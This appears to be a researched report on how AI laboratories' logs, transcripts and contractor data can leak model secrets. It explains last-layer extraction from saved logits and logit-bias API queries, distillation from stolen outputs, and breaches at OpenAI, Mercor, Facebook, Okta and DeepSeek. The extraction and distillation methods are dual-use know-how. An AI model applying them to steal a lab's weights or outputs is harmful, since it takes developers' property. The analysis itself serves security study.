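### How saved logits reveal the last layer

A recording can also hold weights in a form that people may not recognise as weights, such as saved logits. Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. Researchers sometimes save all of them, for instance to compare two checkpoints.

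The model computes the logits in one multiplication. Its earlier layers turn the text so far into a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For that model, 8,192 numbers determine all 128,256 entries of each logit vector.

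A toy model shows why this matters. Let the vocabulary have four tokens and the width be two, with

*W* = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1; 2 −1],

where semicolons separate the rows. The hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) produce the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 3, 3). The third logit vector is twice the first plus the second. Every further vector will also be some mixture of those two, however many the model produces. Someone who sees only the logits can conclude that the width is two.

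The same reasoning works at full size. If *n* saved logit vectors form the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the corresponding hidden states form the columns of *H*, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q* is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It can't exceed *d*, and once *n* is larger than *d*, the rank normally equals *d*. Rounding errors in real logits mean the measured rank isn't exactly *d*, but singular value decomposition still gives *d* large values followed by a sharp drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 full vectors to see this drop on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048.

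The decomposition also gives *WG*, where *W* is the last layer's weight matrix and *G* is an unknown *d* by *d* matrix. Logits alone can't fully determine *W*, because a model with last layer *W* and hidden state *h* produces exactly the same logits as one with last layer *WG* and hidden state *G*⁻¹*h*. If the log also contains the hidden states, *W* can be recovered exactly.

A laboratory can collect the necessary data by accident. A model produces one logit vector for every token it processes, so a single document of a little over 8,192 tokens, or around 6,000 English words, may be enough. At two bytes per logit, the file for a model of Llama 3 70B's size would be about 2.1 gigabytes. The model's last layer is the same size at two bytes per weight, since *W* has 128,256 × 8,192, or about 1.05 billion, values. Storing logits therefore doesn't get around the capacity limit. The risk is that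 a researcher stores the file as "evaluation results", with less care than they would give the weights.

Finding only the width takes less data. Carlini and colleagues point out that the scores for any subset of more than *d* tokens are enough. For a width of 8,192, that is about 134 megabytes.

### Why an abbreviated log is not enough

If a researcher prints the logits with PyTorch's default settings, the recording contains only six columns of the table, which hold the scores for the first three and last three tokens in the vocabulary. Those scores depend on only six rows of *W*, so their rank is at most six, and recording more printouts would not reveal the model's width.

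Many logs instead keep scores for only the highest-scoring tokens at each step, say 20. These tokens vary from step to step, so over time the log covers much of the vocabulary. That is still not enough to work out the weights, because each step adds 8,192 unknown numbers in the hidden state but only 20 known scores, so the gap grows as the log gets longer.

Rounding the saved scores offers less protection. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The calculation still recovered the correct width when the noise was about as large as the logits themselves, while the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. Rounding would therefore make a stolen layer less accurate but probably still reveal the width, though a toy model can't show how much rounding a large model would need.

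A log that records too little to reveal a model's weights may still reveal what the model was working on. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' top 20 logits and predicted attributes of the input that the prompt had not asked about. The predictions beat chance with as few as 100 training examples. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that an observer with the full log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, can recover the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden prompts from these log-probabilities.

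### What outsiders recovered through public services

The best evidence that the calculation works on commercial models comes from early 2024, when two research groups applied it through OpenAI's public interface. Neither had a log of full logits, because the interface returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. But it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called "logit bias". The researchers could reconstruct a whole logit vector by using this setting to push a few tokens at a time into the top results, then subtracting the known bias.

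Carlini and colleagues, working with OpenAI's permission, found that its older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Recovering the last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The typical error was below 0.0007 after they aligned their copy with the real layer using the best choice of *G*. They also measured the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the result and asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

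At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 output vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*). The vectors' singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, though this is less certain than the drop they measured. They reasoned that designers tend to choose powers of two and that corrupted outputs would raise the estimate.

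OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Limiting log-probabilities doesn't remove the problem if the interface still offers logit bias. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the 512 by 64 output layer of a small model, up to a linear transformation, from only its output tokens.

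These restrictions don't protect a laboratory's own files. A saved table of full logits contains what the researchers had to assemble through millions of queries, and it may come from an unreleased model that outsiders can't query.

With a full log, the only remaining obstacle is computing time. Most models normalise the hidden state before the last layer, which puts it on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid's shape would reduce the unknown *G* to a rotation. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would require 33.6 million output vectors for a model of Llama 3 70B's size, and that the queries would cost more than $16 million. Someone with a large enough log would avoid that cost, but fitting the ellipsoid with their method on 64 processor cores would still take thousands of years. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated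 that time from much smaller cases and advise readers not to rely on it.

### Below the last layer

In the Llama example, the last layer makes up about 1.5 per cent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because the steps between layers are not simple multiplications.

Khilar argues that much of a model cannot be recovered from its logits, however many are recorded. In one of her toy networks, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner matrix could change without altering any output. The inputs to that network varied in only eight directions, however, and she leaves open how far the result applies to realistic models.

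Attacks that recover every weight exist for simpler networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) mentions one on a network with 1.2 million parameters. That network lacks the attention layers of a language model and is about 58,000 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model.

Saved internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, could expose more than logits do. Researchers who study how models work often store them. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a log with enough pairs of inputs and outputs determines that matrix exactly. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the pairs take up about 268 megabytes, twice the size of the matrix at the same precision.

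Layers with a curved function in the middle are harder to recover. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked such blocks in small image-recognition models. They recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average alignment of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and built replacement blocks that preserved more than 92 per cent of the full model's predictions. But they could feed the block any input and read its raw output, and they needed 8,193 inputs at small, exact distances from a chosen point. Their formula for the number of inputs is 2*d*² + 1, where *d* is the block's width, so a block with a width of 8,192 would need about 134 million. A log of ordinary work contains whatever activations the text happened to produce, so their method doesn't transfer to it directly.

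### What a fragment is worth

The width of a model helps a competitor estimate its size. A standard design with *L* layers and width *d* has roughly 12*Ld*² parameters, so 80 layers and a width of 8,192 suggest about 64 billion. Companies treat such facts as secrets. OpenAI, for example, left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its technical report. The formula can give far too low an estimate for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Finlayson and colleagues warned of this when they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters at a time.

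Fragments can also prove where a model came from. If a checkpoint appears online, the 36 values in an old printout are enough to check whether it is the one in the recording, since two separately trained models are unlikely to match on all of them. Full logit vectors can also identify a checkpoint. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's output space but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. A laboratory could use this to show that somebody is running its stolen model, and a thief could use it to convince a buyer that the copy is genuine.

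An outsider may also learn what kind of update a developer made by comparing logits from before and after it. If the logits change but the output space stays the same, the developer has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Full retraining also changes the output space.

None of this gives a competitor a working model. The last layer turns hidden states into scores, and a competitor without the other layers has no hidden states to feed it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and Finlayson and colleagues did not expect knowing the model's width to help a competitor improve its own model. A competitor would probably gain more by training its own model on the saved logits, which requires none of the original weights.

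## What leaked model outputs and research notes are worth

A competitor who can't rebuild a model from fragments of its weights can still train on the model's answers or copy the method behind it. The answers and the method can both exist as ordinary text, which takes up little space and can be read without special tools. Even a small piece of text can be useful, since a single sentence can explain why a training run failed.

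### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how little data it needs. Their teacher was a Gemini model from Google, and their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They worked as follows:

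1. They collected 59,029 hard questions, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources.
2. They sent each question to Gemini and saved its reasoning and its answer.
3. They removed badly formatted examples, then questions that the student or a smaller version of it could already solve.
4. They chose a final 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, with a preference for long reasoning.
5. They trained the student to predict Gemini's text one token at a time.

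In the last step, let *x* be the question and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the tokens of Gemini's reasoning and answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −∑ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each of Gemini's tokens, given everything before it. The formula contains nothing from inside the teacher, so a saved transcript is enough.

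Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini itself solved 18. The table compares this result with other choices of data and with three models from other groups, all of about the same size and without the "Wait" trick.

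| Examples used for distillation | Teacher | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | Gemini | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | Gemini | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | Gemini | 53.3% |
| 17,000 (Sky-T1) | QwQ-32B-preview | 43.3% |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-32B) | DeepSeek r1 | 63.3% |
| 800,000 (r1-distill) | DeepSeek r1 | 72.6% |

The test had only 30 problems, and the scores for the chosen 1,000 examples and the full 59,000 differed by one problem, well within the margin of error. The choice of examples mattered more than their number, so a thief with a large, messy store would have to sort it first. The thief wouldn't need to find correct answers, since the researchers graded only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the final set as correct.

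Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training and that the examples only activated the ability. If so, a small set of stolen examples could teach a model a way of working but probably not knowledge it lacks. The results date from January 2025, so they can't show how many examples it would take to improve one of today's best models, which start from a much higher level.

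The 1,000 examples are tiny compared with a model. If each is 5,000 tokens long, at about four characters per token, the whole set is 20 megabytes. A video showing one full screen a second would capture it in under an hour, while a 70-billion-parameter model would take 180 days.

### How a transcript store compares with a distillation campaign

Companies that distil a rival's model collect far more than 1,000 examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

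These figures come from Anthropic's own traffic records, and Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses. None of them had responded publicly when the trade site TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic doesn't report how much their models improved, so the figures show only how much data the companies wanted.

A laboratory's own transcripts could reach a similar scale. The one developer in Khan and Kumar K S's study left 102,233 records in about half a year. A record may be a single message or tool call, so one exchange may contain several. If it contains ten, the developer left about 10,000 exchanges, and 500 people working the same way would leave about 5 million, more than Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. Ten is a guess, but even at a hundred records per exchange, those 500 people would leave about half a million exchanges,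 three times as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

Internal transcripts may also contain reasoning that outsiders struggle to get. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot, in a later phase of its campaign, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If a laboratory's transcripts include its agents' full reasoning, anyone who steals them gets that reasoning without having to reconstruct it.

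The tasks in a transcript are valuable in themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts, so a developer needs a large supply of varied tasks. Anthropic says some distillers want its models to generate tens of thousands of these tasks. A transcript in which an agent repairs a fault and then passes a test describes one such task, though a rival would need the surrounding code to run it.

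Distillers choose prompts to draw out particular skills, while an employee's transcripts contain whatever work came up that day. Much of that work is opening files, renaming functions and rerunning tests, often in code that no other company uses. 5 million such exchanges might therefore yield far fewer useful examples than 5 million prompts written for distillation.

### What outputs reveal before a release

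Once a model is on sale, its stolen outputs are worth roughly what they would cost to buy, plus the trouble of avoiding a ban. Outputs of an unreleased model have no market price because nobody outside the lab can buy them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that distillers value the newest outputs most. Leaked recordings could supply a new model's outputs weeks or months before its release, but most of that advantage would end on release day.

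A handful of outputs is too few to train on but can still inform a competitor. If a transcript shows an unreleased agent finishing a programming job that public models can't do, a rival learns that the job is possible, which may be enough to justify spending money on the same goal. A single impressive sample could be luck, or the best of a hundred attempts. A table of test scores is more reliable evidence of the agent's ability, and it is often in the same notebook.

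Labels and dates can reveal plans too. If the samples come from a model named "launch-candidate-3" and a comment gives the 14th as the deadline for final results, a reader can guess at the release date. A competitor could then bring forward its own announcement or cut its prices without understanding how the model works.

### A training recipe in ten lines of log

The most valuable text in a recording may have nothing to do with a model's answers. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better, and training software writes parts of it into ordinary logs. This log is invented:

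```
run-a  model layers=48 width=6144 batch_tokens=8000000
run-a  data web=0.52 code=0.27 maths=0.14 books=0.07
run-a  step=1000    lr=0.00015  loss=3.41
run-a  step=2000    lr=0.00030  loss=2.88
run-a  step=61400   lr=0.00030  loss=7.95
run-a  stopped: diverged, third time with code above 0.25
run-b  restart from step 0, data web=0.61 code=0.18 maths=0.14 books=0.07
run-b  step=61400   lr=0.00030  loss=2.02
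run-b  step=90000   lr=0.00030  loss=1.93
run-b  step=100000  lr=0.00003  loss=1.84  finished
```

The first line gives the model's shape, which is 48 layers with a width of 6,144. By the formula 12*Ld*², where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the width, the model has about 21.7 billion parameters. Each step uses 8 million tokens, so the finished run of 100,000 steps used 800 billion tokens.

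`lr` is the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. It doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then stays level, so it probably rose in a straight line from zero over the first 2,000 steps. It is still at its peak at step 90,000 and has fallen to a tenth of that by step 100,000. A reader can therefore work out the whole schedule except the exact shape of the final drop. Choosing such a schedule can take developers many trial runs.

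The data lines show how much of the training text came from each source. The laboratory first tried 27 per cent code and ended up with 18 per cent.

The sixth line may be the most valuable, because it could save a competitor planning a similar data mixture from repeating three failed runs. In the first run, the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, jumped to 7.95 when it should have been near 2. According to the note, this was the third such failure with more than a quarter code in the training data. If the two earlier runs got equally far, the three failures used 184,200 steps in total, nearly twice as many as the run that worked.

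The log isn't enough to reproduce the mixture, because it doesn't identify the web pages and code used or explain how the laboratory filtered them. The note also shows only a correlation, since a lower learning rate might have kept the first mixture stable. A competitor with a different model would have to test the idea, though knowing what to look for would make the test easier.

Secrets of this kind also go out of date. OpenAI didn't publish the method behind o1, its 2024 reasoning model, but described the approach as large-scale reinforcement learning. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that many groups had tried to replicate o1, and that DeepSeek had matched its performance with r1, also through reinforcement learning. It's unclear how much OpenAI's short description helped, but keeping the full method secret gave the company a lead of only months.

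### The discussions a hacker read at OpenAI

Researchers also explain their methods to one another in messages, so the hacker who read OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 could take design details without reaching the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. The fullest account is a New York Times report based on two unnamed sources, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

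OpenAI executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a programme on the safety of future AI, then wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has since said it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

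The two sources don't describe anyone using the stolen details, so the case offers little evidence of what they were worth. In the same report, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road". She was speaking in 2024 about harm to the public, and a design that poses little danger to the public can still save a competitor a year of work.

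### Why agent transcripts collect research ideas

People who use coding agents have to write down what they used to keep in their heads. An engineer who changes a training program herself doesn't have to explain the change, and the code repository may record only the new version. If she gives the job to an agent, she has to state what she wants and often why, because the agent has no information about last month's crashes. She might put the main lesson of the ten-line log in one sentence: "Three runs diverged with code above 25 per cent, so cap it at 18 and leave the learning rate alone."

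A session transcript can include the settings of earlier runs and any colleague's notes that the agent reads. It also records the approaches that failed, whereas the repository usually contains only the one that worked. As agents write more of a laboratory's code, transcripts contain more of the reasoning behind it.

If a company stores transcripts from every project in the same database, an intruder could search it for "diverged" or "didn't help" and find the failed experiments, along with the reasons they failed.

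### The Mercor breach

AI companies also let outside contractors see part of their research, and in March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, one of the firms that supply those contractors. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

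The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. LiteLLM's developers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner used in their automated build process. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the malware collected API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from machines that installed it. Companies running LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image installs only preset versions of its components.

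Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors dated 25 June, that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information belonging to only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers operate on their own platforms.

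Contractors have sued Mercor, and Hausfeld, one of their law firms, summarises its complaint in *Mercor Data Breach*. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor's platform held recorded interviews conducted by AI, facial biometric data, tax and bank details, and screenshots of contractors' personal devices taken by monitoring software called Insightful. They also claim that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least seven class actions. Mercor disputes what it calls "speculative claims" and says it complies with the law.

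A group using the name Lapsus$ offered to sell what it said was a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code, and 3 terabytes of video and other material. These claims are unverified. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers doubt the group is Lapsus$ and think the culprit is more likely TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, or someone connected to it. Nolan, citing TechCrunch, writes that samples the seller published appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

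Hausfeld's complaint gives almost the same sizes as the sellers did, but it takes them from public reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding, but neither of Mercor's June statements gives a size.

Two sources told WIRED that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed. In its June update, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its work with the company. These accounts conflict unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

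### Whether the Mercor data would help a competitor

WIRED wrote that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor. Data made to correct one model's weaknesses may do little for another model. Several laboratories hire the same few contracting firms, so some knowledge of what good training data looks like probably spreads between them without theft. A large company that trained on stolen files would also risk a lawsuit, and any employee who knew about the training could reveal it.

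The instructions behind a dataset might be more useful than the data. The Next Web suggests that the Mercor breach may have exposed how laboratories select examples, label them and plan their training, though it infers this from Mercor's position in the industry, not from a confirmed file. Selection rules could be valuable, since well-chosen examples worked much better than random ones in the *s1* experiment. Grading instructions also seem to be in demand, as Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria to provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

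Even a brief description can reveal a lab's priorities. WIRED explained in one clause that Chordus, a Meta project staffed by Mercor contractors, taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. A competitor could learn that much from a channel name and a few messages.

Mercor's main reassurance to its customers is that many of them work on their own platforms. That protects files that never left those platforms, but not what appeared on a contractor's screen if, as the lawsuits allege, monitoring software was taking screenshots. A screenshot could show a customer's instructions next to an unreleased model's answer, and it could be stored on the systems of a company that never held either file. Mercor's June statements don't mention screenshots, so it remains unknown whether the intruder took any.

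## Past leaks from log stores and support files

Mercor has published little about what its intruder took. More is known about four older leaks, at Facebook, the login company Okta, the AI company DeepSeek and the code-hosting site GitHub, because regulators, victims or the researchers who found them described them in detail. The best-documented material from these leaks is credentials and chat logs, not AI research. But AI laboratories keep the same kinds of records: server logs, recordings of browser sessions and logs of automated builds.

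### Passwords in Facebook's internal logs

Facebook is not supposed to store passwords in readable form. Canahuati (2019), in the company statement *Keeping Passwords Secure*, explained that Facebook puts each password through an irreversible calculation and keeps only the result. At the next login, it can repeat the calculation and check that the results match, so its servers need the password itself only for a moment.

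In late 2018, some Facebook servers wrote users' passwords to a log. Most of the passwords belonged to users of Facebook Lite, a version of the app for slow connections and older phones. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), explained the cause after an inquiry. Facebook had a filter that replaced passwords with harmless text before they reached a log, but the filter ran on its core servers. Much of the Lite app runs on separate servers between the phone and the core. Facebook expected those servers to pass sensitive data on without logging it, so it gave them no filter for what they logged directly. A code change in November 2018 and a bug introduced that December caused them to log passwords.

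A Facebook security engineer discovered the problem during a regular search of error logs for passwords, which had begun around November. The engineer found a small set on 7 January 2019 and a far larger one on 31 January. The larger set came from the November change and made up about 85 per cent of the EU users' passwords that Facebook eventually identified. The company then spent a month searching its other systems with an upgraded detection tool, and staff checked the results by hand. The passwords were hard to spot because most sat unlabelled in the middle of longer strings. By April, Facebook put the total at hundreds of millions of Lite users, tens of millions of other Facebook users and millions of Instagram users.

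The passwords were in 109 data tables. Facebook limited 52 of these to particular teams or employees. Any employee with a business reason could open the other 57, and employees had opened 54 of them. Facebook told the regulator in May 2019 that most of the affected data sets were restricted to approved staff, which is hard to reconcile with the figures it gave in August. It also conceded that more than 20,000 employees could have searched some of the tables.

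That last number first came from an unnamed senior Facebook employee who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the security news site that broke the story. The employee also said that the oldest archives with readable passwords dated from 2012, and that about 2,000 engineers and developers had made about nine million queries for data that contained passwords. Facebook said it was misleading to suggest that those queries returned the passwords themselves, because the tables also held a lot of unrelated data. Its investigators manually reviewed about 118,000 queries from around 3,850 employees, looking for any without a business purpose. They found no abuse, and the only queries they found that were aimed at passwords came from the security review itself.

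Few companies could produce evidence that good, but it has gaps. Facebook had records of who read the data for 96.4 per cent of the sources, and those records went back only to 2014. If the insider was right about 2012, nobody can check who read the data in the first two years. The review could also miss an employee who ran an ordinary query for an ordinary reason, noticed a password in the results and wrote it down.

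Automatic deletion helped even though nobody knew the passwords were in the logs. Facebook roughly estimated that 98 per cent of the logged Lite passwords were in tables that deleted their data within 90 days, and said many tables did so within 30. A password copied before deletion can stay useful for years, however, and Facebook did not make users choose new ones.

Facebook had planned to tell the affected users on 1 February but postponed this after the second find. It told the regulator on 21 March, one day after learning that KrebsOnSecurity was about to publish. EU law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Facebook argued that no breach had occurred, because nobody outside the company had seen the passwords. The regulator disagreed because it considered making passwords available to employees who had no authority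 to see them an unauthorised disclosure.

In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission announced a €91 million fine against Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to its summary, €75 million was for inadequate security, €8 million for failing to report the breach and €8 million for failing to document it. In the summary, the commission treated the lack of a filter on the Lite servers as a sign of "a serious and systemic failure". Facebook has since added a filter.

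Facebook acknowledged that the filter would have caught these passwords if it had covered the Lite servers. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it filtered everything entering its central log store but each training cluster also wrote its own unfiltered files.

### How a browser recording let an intruder into Okta's customers

Okta runs logins for other companies. An employee signs in to Okta once and can then open the company's applications, so anyone who controls an Okta administrator's account may be able to create users and give them access to those applications.

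When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which is a web browser's recording of its exchanges with a website. An engineer can use it to reproduce what the customer's browser did. Okta (2023) acknowledged that these files can contain session tokens and cookies, which are small pieces of data that websites store in the browser. A session token is a string that a website gives the browser after a successful login, usually in a cookie. The browser sends it back with every request so the user doesn't have to log in again. Unless the website makes further checks, anyone else who sends the token looks like the same user.

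One exchange in a HAR file looks roughly like this (the fragment is invented and much shortened):

```json
{
  "request": {
    "method": "GET",
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=FAKE-91c4"}
    ],
    "cookies": [
      {"name": "session", "value": "FAKE-91c4"}
    ]
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 200,
    "content": {"text": "Welcome back, administrator"}
  }
}
```

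The token appears in both the `cookies` list and `headers`, so a script that empties only `cookies` leaves a working copy. The file can also include the website's replies, so if a researcher recorded a fault while using an unreleased model in her browser, the file could contain the model's answers as well as her login.

Okta's chief security officer published the company's findings (Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*), and one of the victims, the security company BeyondTrust (2023), published its own timeline. Together they give this sequence:

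1. Okta's support system contained a service account, meaning an account for software rather than a person, which could view and update customers' cases. An Okta employee signed in to a personal Google profile in the Chrome browser on a work laptop. The service account's username and password ended up saved in that personal Google account.
2. An intruder obtained the username and password. Okta thinks the most likely route was a break-in to the employee's Google account or personal device. From 28 September 2023, the intruder could open files that customers had uploaded.
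3. On 2 October, an Okta support agent asked an administrator at BeyondTrust for a HAR file, to help with a fault that had nothing to do with security. The administrator made the recording and uploaded it. It contained a session cookie.
4. Within 30 minutes, the intruder was using that cookie from an internet address in Malaysia. The administrator's account required FIDO2, a login method that resists phishing, but this didn't help because the cookie came from a session in which the administrator had already logged in.
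5. BeyondTrust allowed access to Okta's administration pages only from devices it managed, and this rule turned the intruder away. The intruder then sent the cookie to Okta's API, the interface for programs, which didn't apply the same rule. The API accepted it and created a new account called `svc_network_backup`, a name chosen to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts.
6. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised the alarm. Its staff disabled the new account before the intruder could use it, and cut off the stolen session.

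In all, the intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five of them. We can't work out from these numbers how often a stolen recording leads to a break-in, because only some of the files were HAR files containing tokens.

Customers noticed the attack well before Okta did. *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024) recounts that on 29 September an employee of 1Password, which makes a password manager, received an unexpected email saying that the employee had asked for a list of the company's Okta administrators. A 1Password employee had recently uploaded a HAR file, but Okta's logs didn't show its support team opening the file before the intrusion. 1Password therefore suspected that someone had taken over the employee's account or put malware on a laptop. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password.

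Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because its support system logged file access in two ways. Opening a file from within a support case created one type of log entry, and the investigators searched only for that type. The intruder went straight to the list of files, which created a different type of entry with a different identifier. BeyondTrust meanwhile asked for the logs, and its technology chief, Marc Maiffret, told TechTarget that the logs were missing some requests BeyondTrust knew it had made.

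On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta the internet address that the attacker had used. Three days later, Okta searched for that address and found the service account. On 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's first report, Okta disabled the account and revoked the tokens in the files it knew about. The logs were still missing the intruder's final hours. When Okta recovered those entries, it found more stolen files and revoked more tokens.

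Okta's count of those affected grew again in November. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) disclosed that staff had recreated the reports the intruder ran and found that one contained names and email addresses. According to BTW Media, that report covered every user of the affected support system. Okta said an outside forensics firm later found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what the company had already reported.

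The most obvious missing safeguard was a filter on the upload page to remove secrets. After the breach, Okta advised customers to remove credentials, cookies and tokens from a HAR file before sharing it, Duo reported. But an administrator trying to get a fault fixed may miss a second copy of a token. A filter could do the job more reliably. HAR files store cookies in fields with fixed names, so cookies are easier to find than a key in free text. Finding a token inside a web address or a response would still require a pattern scanner.

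Even deleting the files after one day would not have protected BeyondTrust, because the attacker used the stolen token within 30 minutes. A better second defence is to stop stolen tokens from working on other networks. After the breach, Okta introduced a feature that ties an administrator's token to a network location, so that a change of network forces a new login. This should block attempts like the one from Malaysia.

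### DeepSeek's open log database

Anyone could read DeepSeek's logs without a password. After the company released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined its security because so many people were starting to use its models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. They found about 30 publicly accessible DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to harmless things such as a status page.

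Web traffic normally goes through ports 80 and 443, two of the numbered channels through which programs connect to a computer. Wiz also tried less common ports and found 8123 and 9000 open. Both led to a database that ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that many companies use to store and search logs. Visitors could type database commands into a page of its web interface without logging in. The command `SHOW TABLES` returned a list of every table in the database.

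One table, `log_stream`, held more than a million entries, with dates from 6 January 2025. They contained users' chat history, API keys, directory structures and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. A column recorded which DeepSeek service had written each entry, so the database evidently collected logs from more than one. Combining logs this way is normal and makes faults easier to trace, but it also meant that one unlocked database exposed the records of several services.

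Wiz says that visitors had full control over database operations, so they could presumably have altered or deleted entries as well as copied them. They might also have been able to read passwords and other files from the server itself, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database. Wiz didn't test this, because it only listed what the database contained.

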